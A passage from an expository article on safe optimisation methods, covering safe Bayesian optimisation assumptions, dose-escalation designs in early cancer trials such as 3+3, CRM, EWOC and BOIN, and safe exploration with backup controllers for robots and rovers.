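LoSBO also makes it possible to search over more variables. SafeOpt needs a grid of settings, and a stimulator with four adjustable quantities and 50 values of each has more than six million combinations. Because LoSBO certifies a simple ball around each tested setting, an ordinary optimiser can search inside the balls without a grid. Fiedler and colleagues tried such a variant on standard test functions with up to ten variables, but on those functions they compared it only with random search.

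LoSBO's weakness is that the user still has to know L and E. In the stimulator example, it makes the same mistake as SafeOpt at 3.0 mA because it uses the same wrong slope. The tests on 100 functions could not reveal this problem because the researchers had calculated L from the true functions and added 10%.

The error limit is not easy to find either. If rating errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, they have no maximum, and about 2.3% of ratings will be more than 0.4 points too high. Over 20 trials, there is a 37% chance of at least one such rating. Doubling E to 0.8 makes this very unlikely, but the first trial then certifies currents only up to 2.3 mA. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E for another reason. Near the safety limit, an unlucky rating can make a safe setting look unsafe, and this false alarm may trigger a costly emergency stop.

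L is easier to discuss than the norm because it is the steepest slope. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and say that practitioners have to judge the assumption case by case. Stenger and colleagues mention an application to steering controllers for cars, but add that finding an upper limit on L in practice is "not trivial". The assumption is fairly credible for a car because engineers can write down equations for it, but nobody has comparable equations for how a patient's discomfort grows with current.

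### Three ways to assume less

Guaranteeing that no trial will fail requires some assumption. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about learning systems in general, noting that without assumptions about how the unknown system behaves, nobody can certify any way of controlling it as safe. Three recent methods each remove part of what SafeOpt requires, but each has a trade-off.

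The failure-rate method in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* needs no assumptions about smoothness, but it has to allow some failures. It converts a running score of past failures into β. In a search of 100 trials with a 5% failure allowance, a starting score of zero and an update rate of 1, β starts at zero. The search may then try any setting whose predicted comfort is at or above the limit, even if its predicted chance of being unsafe is 50%. If the first trial fails, β rises to about 2.2. If the second fails too, β becomes infinite, and the search has to stay within its initial safe set for about the next 30 trials.

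This retreat keeps the total number of failures within the allowance, but it means the method still depends on the first premise. If the starting current is uncomfortable, or becomes so during treatment, retreating to it does not protect the patient.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, from December 2025, addresses the noise assumptions behind SafeOpt's bounds, which are that large errors are rare and that errors are of similar size at every setting. Its method draws many random samples from a model of the noise and uses the largest as a limit on the error. With one function and the paper's parameter values, it needs 71 samples for the first trial and 128 for the twentieth. It can handle frequent large errors and noise that varies with the setting, but it still requires the RKHS norm, which the paper's simulations set to 1.

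The user also has to be able to sample from the true noise distribution. A clinician could ask the patient to rate 1 mA many times, but this would not show how erratic the ratings become at 3 mA. In the paper's test with difficult noise, ordinary safe Bayesian optimisation tried unsafe settings and the new method did not. However, the ordinary method was set to assume noise of size 0.00001, while the noise at a setting of 0.5 would have had a scale of 0.1. Its failure shows the danger of badly underestimating noise, but provides little evidence about the effect of frequent large errors in particular.

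The method in the April 2026 paper on function-based uncertainty needs neither a norm nor a Lipschitz constant. The user supplies a way to generate random curves that could plausibly be the unknown function. The method generates many curves, adjusts each to agree with the results so far, and uses the highest and lowest values at each setting as the confidence bounds. In one example, the standard formula required 21,338 curves, while a refined procedure needed 674 for the final bounds and generated 1,877 in all. The curves can include sudden jumps, which most kernels rule out.

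In exchange, the method loses SafeOpt's worst-case guarantee, which covers every function up to a given complexity. The new guarantee holds only if the real function behaves like another random draw from the same generator. If the generator never produces a cliff at 2.5 mA, the bounds will not account for one. The paper leaves the effect of a wrong generator to future work.

The paper also reports a test on a real pendulum, in which the method tuned two control settings over 20 trials without exceeding the limits on the pendulum's angles. The guarantee allowed a 10% risk at each trial. Over 20 trials these risks add up to 200%, so the guarantee put no limit on the chance of a failure during the run. The result is encouraging but comes from a single search.

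### Weak effects in brain stimulation

Noise is an especially serious problem in brain stimulation. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge collected 42 studies of how stimulation or drugs changed measures such as memory or reaction time within the same person. They expressed each effect as Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual measurements. The mean was 0.42, and about a third of the studies had effects below 0.2. Reaction times had the smallest effects, at 0.27 on average. In one study of patients, deep brain stimulation almost certainly shortened reaction times, but d was only 0.185, so one could learn almost nothing about the effect from a single response.

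In the stimulator example, the noise in the comfort ratings has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If it were 2 points, a safe search would barely move, because a rating of 8.4 at 1 mA would give a lower bound of about 3.9, too low to certify any new current. The patient would have to rate the same current about 100 times to match the precision of a single rating with the original noise.

Even ordinary Bayesian optimisation struggles when effects are small. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge simulated eight sessions of 150 trials each. When the best setting had an effect above 0.3, all five methods reached at least 80% of the achievable benefit. At 0.2, the best method reached 70%. At 0.1, only two did better than choosing settings at random, even after all 1,200 trials.

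They blame this mainly on the search's frequent sampling at the edges of the range. Across their simulations, more sampling at the edges was associated with worse results, but it accounted for only about 17% of the variation. Their repair is better evidence. It removes the model's uncertainty at the edges and at the safety limit, and with it the best result after the first session rose from 7% to 65% of the achievable benefit.

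The size of that gain may not carry over to patients. In the simulations, the benefit was always zero at zero stimulation and at the safety limit, as the repaired model assumes. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge acknowledge that the repaired search cannot find a patient's best setting if it lies right at the edge of the range. They suggest widening the range in that case, but a clinician cannot do so when the edge is a safety limit.

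These simulations gave the optimiser the true safety limit, which is sometimes realistic. How much stimulation a person can tolerate depends largely on the charge in each pulse (the current multiplied by the pulse's duration), and engineers have established limits on charge. If the limit were 50 nanocoulombs, a current of 500 microamps would be acceptable for 100 microseconds, and 250 microamps for 200 microseconds. But a clinician can't tell from a charge limit when a particular patient will feel pain or have a seizure. For limits that have to be learned, Dastin-van Rijn and Widge refer readers to SafeOpt and similar methods, which require their own assumptions.

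Live studies differ in how much they relied on the algorithm itself for safety. In the experiment on six rats, the computer optimised reaction time, which does not measure pain, so such a search is only as safe as the range of currents the experimenters allow. The 2024 algorithm SAFE-OPT builds a safety constraint into the search. Sarikhani and colleagues' automatic system enforced a limit on side effects during live tests on seven patients. Its statistical protection depended on the kernel and the width of the bounds, but it also had a cap on each voltage increase that did not.

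A cap on step size limits how bad a violation can be, though it does not prevent every one. Suppose the clinician raises the current by 0.1 mA at a time and stops as soon as comfort falls below 5. On the steep slope beyond 2.5 mA, comfort drops from 6 to 5.4 at 2.6 mA and to 4.8 at 2.7 mA, where the search stops. The patient ends up 0.2 points below the limit instead of 2. This requires no kernel, norm or Lipschitz constant, as long as the discomfort shows up straight away. However, it takes 15 steps to get from 1 mA to 2.5 mA, which SafeOpt did in one.

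## Raising doses in early clinical trials

Doctors testing a new cancer drug raise the dose in steps, much as a clinician raises a stimulator's current by 0.1 mA at a time. They give a low dose to a few patients, watch for severe side effects, and decide whether the next patients should get more. The starting dose is the initial safe set. The safety function is the proportion of patients who would have a dose-limiting toxicity at each dose, and the safety threshold is a target for that proportion, often between 20% and 33%. The doctors are looking for the maximum tolerated dose, which is the highest dose at which this proportion is at or below the target.

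Doctors accept such a high target because these patients usually have advanced cancer and have run out of standard treatments. Investigators set the target higher for reversible side effects and lower for life-threatening ones (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010, *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*). With a 30% target, up to three in ten patients will have a severe side effect even at a correctly chosen dose.

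Dose escalation relies on the assumption that toxicity rises with dose. This is weaker than assuming a known Lipschitz constant, as SafeOpt does, because it doesn't specify how fast toxicity rises. If one dose is acceptable, every lower dose is too, so no acceptable dose lies above an unacceptable one. But doctors cannot infer from this assumption that any dose higher than those already tested is safe. If 40 mg harms nobody, 50 mg could still harm 5% of patients or 90%. Doctors cannot rule out such harm, but they can limit it by raising the dose in small steps and treating few patients at each step.

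### The 3+3 rule

The oldest common method is the 3+3 rule, which doctors can apply without a computer. They treat three patients at one dose and watch them for a treatment cycle, usually three to six weeks.

- If none of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get the next dose up.
- If one of the three has a dose-limiting toxicity, three more patients get the same dose. The trial moves up only if none of the new patients has one.
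- If two or more patients at a dose have a dose-limiting toxicity, the trial stops and the doctors take the dose below as the maximum tolerated dose.

Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, give the chance that the rule moves past a dose whose true rate of dose-limiting toxicity is p:

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients has a toxicity. The second is the chance that exactly one of them does and none of the next three does.

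Multiplying these chances from one dose to the next gives the likely course of a whole trial. The table shows the results for an invented drug with five doses.

| Dose | True rate of dose-limiting toxicity | Chance of moving past this dose | Chance that the trial reaches this dose | Chance that the rule chooses this dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 97% | 100% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 91% | 97% | 26% |
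| 3 | 20% | 71% | 88% | 32% |
| 4 | 30% | 49% | 63% | 26% |
| 5 | 50% | 17% | 31% | 5% |

With a 30% target, the correct dose is dose 4, but the rule selects it in only about a quarter of trials. In 69% of trials it selects a lower dose or none. The average trial treats about 15 patients, of whom about 11 get less than dose 4, three get dose 4, and one gets dose 5, which half of patients cannot tolerate.

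The 3+3 rule does better with a lower target. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list its natural target as roughly 20% to 25%, and dose 3 is its most frequent choice here. However, investigators cannot set the rule to a target they prefer, such as 10% or 30%. The rule also ignores results from other doses and gives no instruction for a group of four or five patients. *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* notes that investigators then have to use their own rules, which are often subjective.

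### The continual reassessment method

The continual reassessment method uses every result so far to estimate the whole curve relating dose to toxicity. Suppose a trial with a target toxicity rate of 30% has treated 12 patients. Dose-limiting toxicities occurred in none of the three patients at dose 1, none of the three at dose 2, and one of the six at dose 3. For simplicity, suppose also that one of four curves is correct and that all four were equally likely before the trial.

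| Curve | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 | Probability after 12 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1% | 3% | 6% | 12% | 25% | 30% |
| Moderate | 3% | 6% | 12% | 25% | 40% | 37% |
| Strong | 6% | 12% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| Very strong | 12% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 7% |

The last column depends on how well each curve predicted the results. On the moderate curve, the chance of seeing this pattern is proportional to

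0.97³ × 0.94³ × 0.12 × 0.88⁵ ≈ 0.048.

The same calculation for all four curves gives a total of 0.130, so the moderate curve has a probability of 0.048 / 0.130, or 37%.

The method then averages the four curves, weighting each by its probability. The estimated rate is 15% at dose 3, 27% at dose 4 and 41% at dose 5. In the version that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe, the next patient gets the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target without exceeding it, which is dose 4. The trial cannot skip an untested dose. It ends after a planned number of patients, or when the recommended dose has stayed the same for a set number of consecutive patients.

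Real trials use a continuous family of curves instead of four. The choice of family matters most early in a trial, when there are few results to correct it.

### Escalation with overdose control

Dose 4 has a 33% chance of being too toxic, even though its estimated rate of 27% looks acceptable. Its rate is 40% on the strong curve and 55% on the very strong curve, and 33% is the combined probability of those two curves. Escalation with overdose control limits this risk by giving the next patient the highest dose whose chance of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose is at most a set value, α. An α of 25% rules out dose 4. Dose 3's rate exceeds the target only on the very strong curve, which has a probability of 7%, so the next patients get dose 3 again.

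The value of α also sets how heavily the method weighs an overdose against an underdose. Tighiouart and Rogatko show that the method chooses the same dose as an investigator who considers each milligram too much to be (1 − α)/α times as bad as each milligram too little. With α at 25%, an overdose counts three times as much as an underdose of the same size. "Overdose" here means a dose above the maximum tolerated dose, so α does not limit an individual patient's risk of a severe side effect.

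Doctors have used the method on patients since at least 1999, when a trial at Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia tested the drug R115777. The possible doses ranged from 60 to 600 mg per square metre of body surface. The investigators started with α at 30% and raised it gradually to 50%, where overdoses and underdoses counted equally. After 33 patients, the recommended dose was 328 mg/m². The 95% interval for the maximum tolerated dose still ran from 160.5 to 536.1 mg/m², or 70% of the original range.

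A trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib used a fixed α of 25%. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) reports that the investigators chose 750 mg, a dose with an estimated 7.3% chance of causing dose-limiting toxicity in more than a third of patients.

### BOIN

The Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN, replaces the curve with two fixed boundaries. For a target toxicity rate of 30%, the dose goes up if the observed rate at the current dose is 0.236 or lower, and down if it is 0.358 or higher. Otherwise the next patients get the same dose. *Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial* applies these boundaries to six patients. One toxicity gives a rate of 0.167, so the dose goes up, and two give 0.333, so it stays the same.

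The boundaries come from three rates that clinicians choose in advance: the target φ, a rate φ₁ that is low enough to suggest an ineffective dose, and a rate φ₂ that is clearly too high. *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* gives the formula for the lower boundary as

ln[(1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ)] / ln[φ(1 − φ₁) / (φ₁(1 − φ))].

With φ at 0.30 and φ₁ at 0.18, the lower boundary is 0.236. An observed rate of 23.6% fits true rates of 18% and 30% equally well. The same calculation with 30% and 42% gives the upper boundary.

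Investigators can print all of BOIN's dosing decisions on one sheet before the trial starts, which makes it almost as easy to use as the 3+3 rule. Unlike the 3+3 rule, BOIN lets them choose the target toxicity rate. The trial can also return to a dose it has left, so data from later patients can correct an unlucky early result.

### One more side effect

The 12 results above show how the four methods differ. The last column of the next table shows what would have happened if one more patient at dose 3 had experienced a dose-limiting toxicity.

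| Method | One toxicity in six at dose 3 | Two toxicities in six at dose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3+3 rule | Move to dose 4 | Stop and choose dose 2 |
| Continual reassessment | Move to dose 4 (estimated rate 27%) | Stay at dose 3 (estimated rate 23%, against 37% at dose 4) |
| Overdose control, α = 25% | Stay at dose 3 (33% chance that dose 4 is too high) | Stay at dose 3 (23% chance that dose 3 is too high) |
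| BOIN | Move to dose 4 (observed rate 0.167) | Stay at dose 3 (observed rate 0.333) |

One patient's result changes the 3+3 rule's decision from raising the dose to stopping for good and recommending dose 2. Six patients are too few for such a firm conclusion. With one toxicity in six, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.4% to 64%. The other three methods have no better evidence at this point, but under them the trial continues and later results can change the dose.

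Overdose control's decision in the last column is close. Slightly more pessimistic curves would raise the 23% above the 25% limit, and the next patients would move down to dose 2. A trial team has to defend its choice of curves before it has any patient data to test them against.

### Correct doses and overdoses in simulation

Researchers compare designs by simulation because they cannot repeat the same trial on patients many times. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated eleven designs with a target toxicity rate of about 20%, running 10,000 trials for each combination of design and toxicity curve. Continual reassessment, overdose control and BOIN all performed well. A 5+5 rule was equally accurate on two of the three curves but needed more patients. All the designs were much more accurate when the right dose's toxicity rate differed clearly from those of neighbouring doses.

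*A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* also found, across 15 hypothetical drugs, that the 3+3 rule generally chose the correct dose less often than its competitors. Strict overdose control, which ruled out any dose with more than a 25% chance of being too toxic, tended to stop trials early and often missed the right dose when it was the lowest one. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe the same trade-off in another set of simulations. Overdose control overdosed fewer patients than continual reassessment did, but with a fixed α it was slower to settle on the right dose.

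*BE-BOIN* gives exact figures for three versions of BOIN and one of continual reassessment. TITE-BOIN can keep enrolling patients while earlier ones are still under observation. BF-BOIN assigns extra patients to lower doses that the trial has already found acceptable. BE-BOIN and BE-CRM, the version of continual reassessment, do both. The table covers the first two simulated drugs, and the number of overdosed patients has been converted to a share of all patients treated.

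| Design | Drug 1: correct dose chosen | Drug 1: patients overdosed | Drug 2: correct dose chosen | Drug 2: patients overdosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TITE-BOIN | 53.9% | 26% | 42.7% | 14% |
| BF-BOIN | 59.7% | 21% | 48.2% | 10% |
| BE-BOIN | 56.9% | 22% | 47.1% | 10% |
| BE-CRM | 53.2% | 25% | 45.7% | 13% |

Across all the simulated drugs, BE-BOIN found the maximum tolerated dose in 55.4% of trials and BE-CRM in 52.0%. BE-CRM also overdosed an average of 3.9 more patients per trial. Because BE-CRM raises doses more readily, it did better when the highest dose was the maximum tolerated dose, finding it in 86.9% of trials compared with 67.9% for BE-BOIN.

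Even with about 70 to 80 patients per trial, these designs choose the wrong dose in nearly half of trials. The 3+3 rule's 26% in the earlier example is not directly comparable, because that example involved a different drug and about 15 patients. Some of the newer designs' advantage may come from treating more people.

### When the dose is too low

Even if a trial harms nobody, its patients may be undertreated. In the 3+3 example, 11 of the 15 patients got less than the right dose. Some of those doses may have been too weak to slow the cancer, and a patient with an advanced tumour may not have time for another trial. Healthy volunteers lose nothing medically by taking too little of a drug, so there is a stronger case for starting them on very low doses.

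Choosing too low a dose can also harm people outside the trial. If investigators carry that dose into the next phase, a useful drug may look ineffective and its developer may abandon it.

Faster escalation means fewer patients receive doses too weak to help them, but it raises the risk of giving patients toxic doses. An accelerated design treats one patient at each dose until someone has a dose-limiting toxicity, and then switches to the 3+3 rule. If half of patients cannot tolerate a dose, a trial that tests it on one patient has a 50% chance of moving on to a higher dose, compared with 17% under the 3+3 rule.

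Overdose control sets an explicit limit, α, on the chance of an overdose. Tighiouart and Rogatko cite a proof that, provided the model is right, it gives the smallest average underdose of any method that stays within this limit.

Both harms can occur in one trial if patients differ in how well they tolerate the drug. Tighiouart and Rogatko showed that in a trial of another cancer drug, ABR-217620, ignoring an important predictor of toxicity when assigning doses would have given many patients severe side effects and many others too little of the drug. As with the patients whose kidneys were impaired, the remedy is to set a separate dose limit for each kind of patient.

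### When a higher dose brings no more benefit

Most of these designs do not measure benefit, because a tumour can take months to respond and the next dosing decision is due in weeks. They look for the highest tolerable dose, assuming that benefit, like toxicity, keeps rising with the dose. That assumption was reasonable for chemotherapy, which poisons dividing cells. In published trials of many kinds of treatment, toxicity generally keeps rising with the dose, but there is little evidence that benefit does.

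For example, if one dose of a drug aimed at a single receptor fills 90% of the receptors, the formula used earlier for TGN1412 implies that twice that dose fills about 95%. If the benefit comes from blocking the receptors, doubling the dose helps the patient very little. Toxicity may keep rising, because the extra drug can act on other parts of the body. Investigators looking for the maximum tolerated dose would still choose the doubled dose if few enough patients had severe side effects. If the drug is mild enough, the trial may never find a maximum tolerated dose.

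The usual definition of toxicity makes the problem worse. Trials usually count only severe side effects during the first treatment cycle, but patients may take a modern drug for months or years. A year of moderate diarrhoea would not count. At a 2025 meeting described in AACR's *What Is a ‘Tolerable’ Dose?*, the oncologist Patricia LoRusso said that high doses can make patients stop taking a drug, keep it from being approved, or lead to its withdrawal from the market. (AACR is the American Association for Cancer Research.)

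### Project Optimus

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose doses of cancer drugs. It issued its final guidance in August 2024, according to Targeted Oncology's *A Review of Early-Phase Trial Design in the Era of Project Optimus* (2025). Under the guidance, companies should consider benefit as well as toxicity, including milder and later side effects, and should compare two or more doses, preferably by assigning patients to them at random (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, 2026). These are usually the maximum tolerated dose and one or two lower doses.

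The comparison doesn't have to be large enough to prove which dose works better, so its result can mislead. Suppose tumours shrink in 40% of patients at one dose and 30% at another. With 30 patients on each, the less effective dose will look at least as good about a quarter of the time. The extra patients still provide a good deal of information about milder side effects, which are more common and so easier to compare.

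Critics object that comparing doses can harm patients. *US FDA's Dose Optimization Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments of Oncology Approvals* reports two of their concerns. Companies might enrol more people at several doses before anyone knows whether the drug works, and people with a life-threatening disease might get too little of it. The first concern is a good reason to wait for signs of benefit before adding patients. The second is weaker when the lower dose has already shrunk tumours. But without any comparison, every later patient may take a needlessly toxic dose.

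### What trials use now

Statisticians have proposed far more designs than doctors have adopted. Riviere and colleagues found 491 papers presenting a new or extended method, and more than 60% of these methods relied on a model of the dose curve. Their review also compiles several counts of the methods used in trials.

| Trials counted | Share using the 3+3 rule |
|---|---|
| 84 trials of targeted drugs, 2000–2010 | 49% |
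| Cancer trials, 2020–2022 | 73.9% |
| Industry-sponsored cancer protocols, 2021–2024 | 40% |

These counts cover different kinds of trial, so they do not show a rise followed by a fall. *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (2020) described both the 3+3 rule and continual reassessment as standard practice, but model-based designs, including continual reassessment, made up only 6.4% of the trials in the 2020–2022 count.

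The last row comes from *Impact of Food and Drug Administration Project Optimus Guidance*, a study of 367 phase 1 cancer trials that Bhamidipati, Jones and colleagues published in *JCO Oncology Advances* in 2025. Bayesian designs rose from 48% to 75% of trials over the four years, according to co-author Vivek Subbiah's summary in OncoDaily, *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials*. BOIN alone accounted for 32% of the protocols. Much of the change may therefore have been a switch from one printed decision table to a better one, with few hospitals running complex models.

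The share of trials that now compare doses is less clear. Subbiah wrote that 30% include a plan to optimise the dose. The lead author, Deepak Bhamidipati, said in Targeted Oncology's *FDA's Project Optimus Drives Increased Dose Optimization in Early Trials* (2025) that the share rose from under 20% in 2021 to the vast majority in 2024. Both statements can be right only if 30% is an average over the four years and most of the rise came late in that period.

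Project Optimus may not be the only cause of BOIN's rise. The FDA formally accepted BOIN as fit for finding the maximum tolerated dose in 2021, the year the project began, and easy-to-use software was available. Riviere and colleagues say that nobody can separate these influences. Wider use of BOIN also does not solve the problem of accounting for benefit, because the original design uses only toxicity data, as *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* points out. Later versions add measures of benefit.

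### Machine-learning designs

Overdose control and BOIN have guided real trials. Published tests of the newer machine-learning designs below used only simulated patients or existing records.

*SDF-Bayes* (2021) deals with combinations of two drugs, where the assumption that toxicity rises with dose is much less useful. Raising both doses raises toxicity, but if one dose goes up and the other goes down, doctors cannot tell from this assumption which combination is more toxic. With four doses of each drug, 36 of the 120 possible pairs of combinations cannot be ordered by toxicity in this way.

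SDF-Bayes more often tests dose combinations close to the limit of acceptable toxicity, where there is most to learn. Its developers ran 5,000 simulated trials of 60 patients on each set of toxicity rates, with a target rate of 30%. They counted a trial as unsafe if more than 35% of its patients had a dose-limiting toxicity, and they allowed at most 5% of trials to be unsafe. SDF-Bayes met this requirement on every set and chose the wrong combination less often than the competing methods they named.

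The safety condition is a failure budget for the whole trial, allowing up to 21 of the 60 patients to have a toxicity. Such a budget can permit a high rate of harm in one group if the rate is low in another. If 40 patients get a mild combination and eight of them have a toxicity, 13 of the other 20 could also have one without the trial counting as unsafe.

Gaussian process designs apply SafeOpt's ideas to dose-finding. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) adds the assumption that the safety function always rises in a known direction, so the search has only one boundary to find. *ESCADA* (2021) also allows for differences between patients, and repeats the criticism behind GoOSE that SafeOpt runs unnecessary trials at the edge of the safe set. Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues presented SAFE-T in 2024. It models both toxicity and benefit for patients who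 respond differently, and they tested it on simulated trials.

Bandit methods can weigh benefit against harm directly. Kanrar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials*, run two Thompson samplers, one for benefit and one for safety. For each patient, the method draws plausible values of both for every dose and combines them as

w × benefit + (1 − w) × safety,

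where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the investigators set in advance. It repeats the draws many times and assigns each dose with a probability equal to the share of draws in which that dose scored highest. Kanrar and colleagues tested this in simulations and on data from an earlier trial for alopecia areata, a disease that causes hair loss.

Like any single score, this one has no safety threshold, so a large benefit can make up for poor safety. The method would therefore be a poor choice for a first trial in people. Kanrar and colleagues intend it for a later phase, when earlier trials have already excluded the most dangerous doses.

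*Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) keeps overdose control but drops the assumption that toxicity follows a curve of a known shape. The model adds 200 small decision trees, each of which divides the doses into ranges and gives each range one value. One version forces every tree to rise or stay level as the dose increases, and another corrects the combined curve afterwards.

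Lee tested both versions against three simpler models on seven toxicity curves, with 100 simulated trials of 45 patients on each. On a curve made of straight segments, the trees ended about 3% from the true maximum tolerated dose, compared with 10% for the simpler models, and cut dose-limiting toxicities from 3.9 to 2.0 per trial. On a straight line, the simplest model came closest, ending 1.2% from the true dose, compared with 3% to 4% for the trees. On a square-root curve, the two simplest models caused no toxicities but ended 20% and 36% too low.

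Much of these simulated patients' safety came from a cap on each dose increase. The doses started at 6 and could rise by at most 3.5 for each new group of three patients, so the last of the 15 groups could get no more than 55. Since the true maximum tolerated dose was 50, any model, however bad, could overdose only the last six patients, and by no more than 10%. In a trial of 30 patients, the same cap would prevent the doses from reaching the right level, because no one could get more than 37.5, which is a quarter too low.

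Riviere and colleagues give several reasons why hospitals don't use designs like these. Only about half of recent papers offer software. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations, and the measurements a design needs may arrive after the next patient is due. A safety board can check a BOIN decision with one division, but it would have to trust a program to check Lee's trees.

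## Tuning machines that can crash

Engineers can take risks with a machine that doctors cannot take with a patient. A laboratory can keep several drones and spare rotors in case of a crash. A computer can interrupt a trial within milliseconds, whereas doctors cannot withdraw a drug that is already in the blood. After a trial, engineers can usually return the machine to its starting position and recharge its battery, so one trial has little effect on the next.

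The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland has no spare for its proton accelerator. A protection system stops the beam when losses get too high, but Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* that restarting is slow and that operators often consider such a shutdown unacceptable.

### Learning from crashes

Where crashes do little harm, engineers may accept a certain number of them, in effect a failure budget. But a crashed trial often produces no score. If a drone hits the floor one second into a five-second test, nobody knows how accurately it would have flown for the remaining four seconds.

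The simplest way to score a crash is to assign it a fixed penalty. Suppose the errors in successful flights range from 0.1 to 0.5 metres, and the engineer records every crash as an error of 10 metres. A Gaussian process poorly fits a jump from 0.3 to 10 between neighbouring settings, so its predictions for good settings near the jump become unreliable. Stenger and colleagues describe a method that replaces the missing score with the model's own pessimistic prediction. If the model predicted an error of 0.3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1, the crash might be recorded as 0.5. This steers the search away from the setting without creating such a large jump in the data. Other researchers train a separate model to predict which settings will crash, but that model needs some crashes to learn from.

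### Recoverability

A machine also has dynamics, meaning that its position, speed and temperature at one moment affect what can happen next. An action may do no harm at first but make a later crash unavoidable. A state is recoverable if some sequence of actions from there avoids damage.

Suppose a test car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

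v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

| Distance from the wall when full braking begins | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 m | Stops 10 m short |
| 40 m | Stops just at the wall |
| 38 m | Hits the wall at 4.5 m/s |
| 30 m | Hits the wall at 10 m/s |

When the car is 38 metres from the wall, it is undamaged and three seconds from impact, but no action can prevent the collision. A safety function that measured only the current distance to the wall would give a clearance of 38 metres. The useful measure is the distance that would be left after braking, which has just fallen below zero.

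SafeOpt can handle dynamics by treating a complete run as one evaluation. The safety function is then the car's smallest distance from the wall during the run. This works for choosing a controller's settings before the car sets off, but not for protecting a car already moving with a bad setting.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safe exploration as keeping the ability to return to a home state with a chosen probability. They give the example of a beginner learning to fly a model helicopter, who lifts it slightly off the ground, sets it down again, and for a long time stays low enough that cutting the power would land it safely.

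Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return plan that works with the chosen probability across all the maps a rover considers possible, because knowing that a way back exists is not enough. Suppose the rover can drive into a valley with one exit, equally likely to be to the north or the west, and will get stuck if it tries the wrong side. A way out certainly exists, but the rover has only an even chance of choosing it.

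Checking this condition exactly can take an impractical amount of computing, so their method uses a stricter condition that is quick to check. They tested it with a simulated rover on a real height map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

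| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety rule soon got stuck in a crater, so even the rover with the strictest rule in the table learned more than twice as much. But among the rovers with a rule, the less cautious ones learned more. The results show one journey at each level, so luck may explain part of the difference. The rover's owner has to decide whether a better map is worth a 30% chance of losing the rover. The risk over a whole journey may be higher than the stated level, because the rover makes a new plan after every move and the rule applies to each plan separately.

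A simpler version that planned with the average of the possible maps did as badly as having no safety rule, even at 98%. Averaging hides the problem in the valley, because an exit to the north and an exit to the west that each appear in only half the possible maps can together look like a dependable way out.

Once Moldovan and Abbeel's rover has seen the terrain, it can identify which moves would strand it. The rover in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) has to learn which moves are safe. The paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from places known to be safe and uses a Gaussian process to estimate whether nearby places are safe, as SafeOpt does with settings. It also requires a safe route to each new place and a safe route back. The method assumes that each action always has the same result, which is reasonable for a slow rover on firm ground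 but not for a drone in gusty wind.

### Backup controllers

A backup controller lets the search cross the regions of unsafe settings that stop SafeOpt. The engineer tries a setting that may be unsafe and, if the machine comes close to failing, switches to a controller known to work. GoSafe introduced this method for safe Bayesian optimisation, but it had to map the machine's safe states as well as the safe settings, and it worked poorly with more than three state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to map the safe states.

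GoSafeOpt alternates between two stages. In the first, it runs a search like SafeOpt's and records every state the machine passes through. If a controller brought a robot arm safely from its starting point to its goal, it can do the same from any point along that path. Each successful run therefore provides a backup controller for hundreds of states without extra trials.

In the second stage, the algorithm tries a setting outside the safe set. At every check, it looks for a recorded state xₛ, with its controller, that satisfies

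ℓ ≥ L × (d(x, xₛ) + m).

Here ℓ is the lower bound on that controller's safety margin, d(x, xₛ) is the distance from the current state x to the recorded one, L is the most the margin can change per unit of distance, and m is the furthest the machine can move before the next check. If no recorded state qualifies, the backup with the largest remaining margin takes over.

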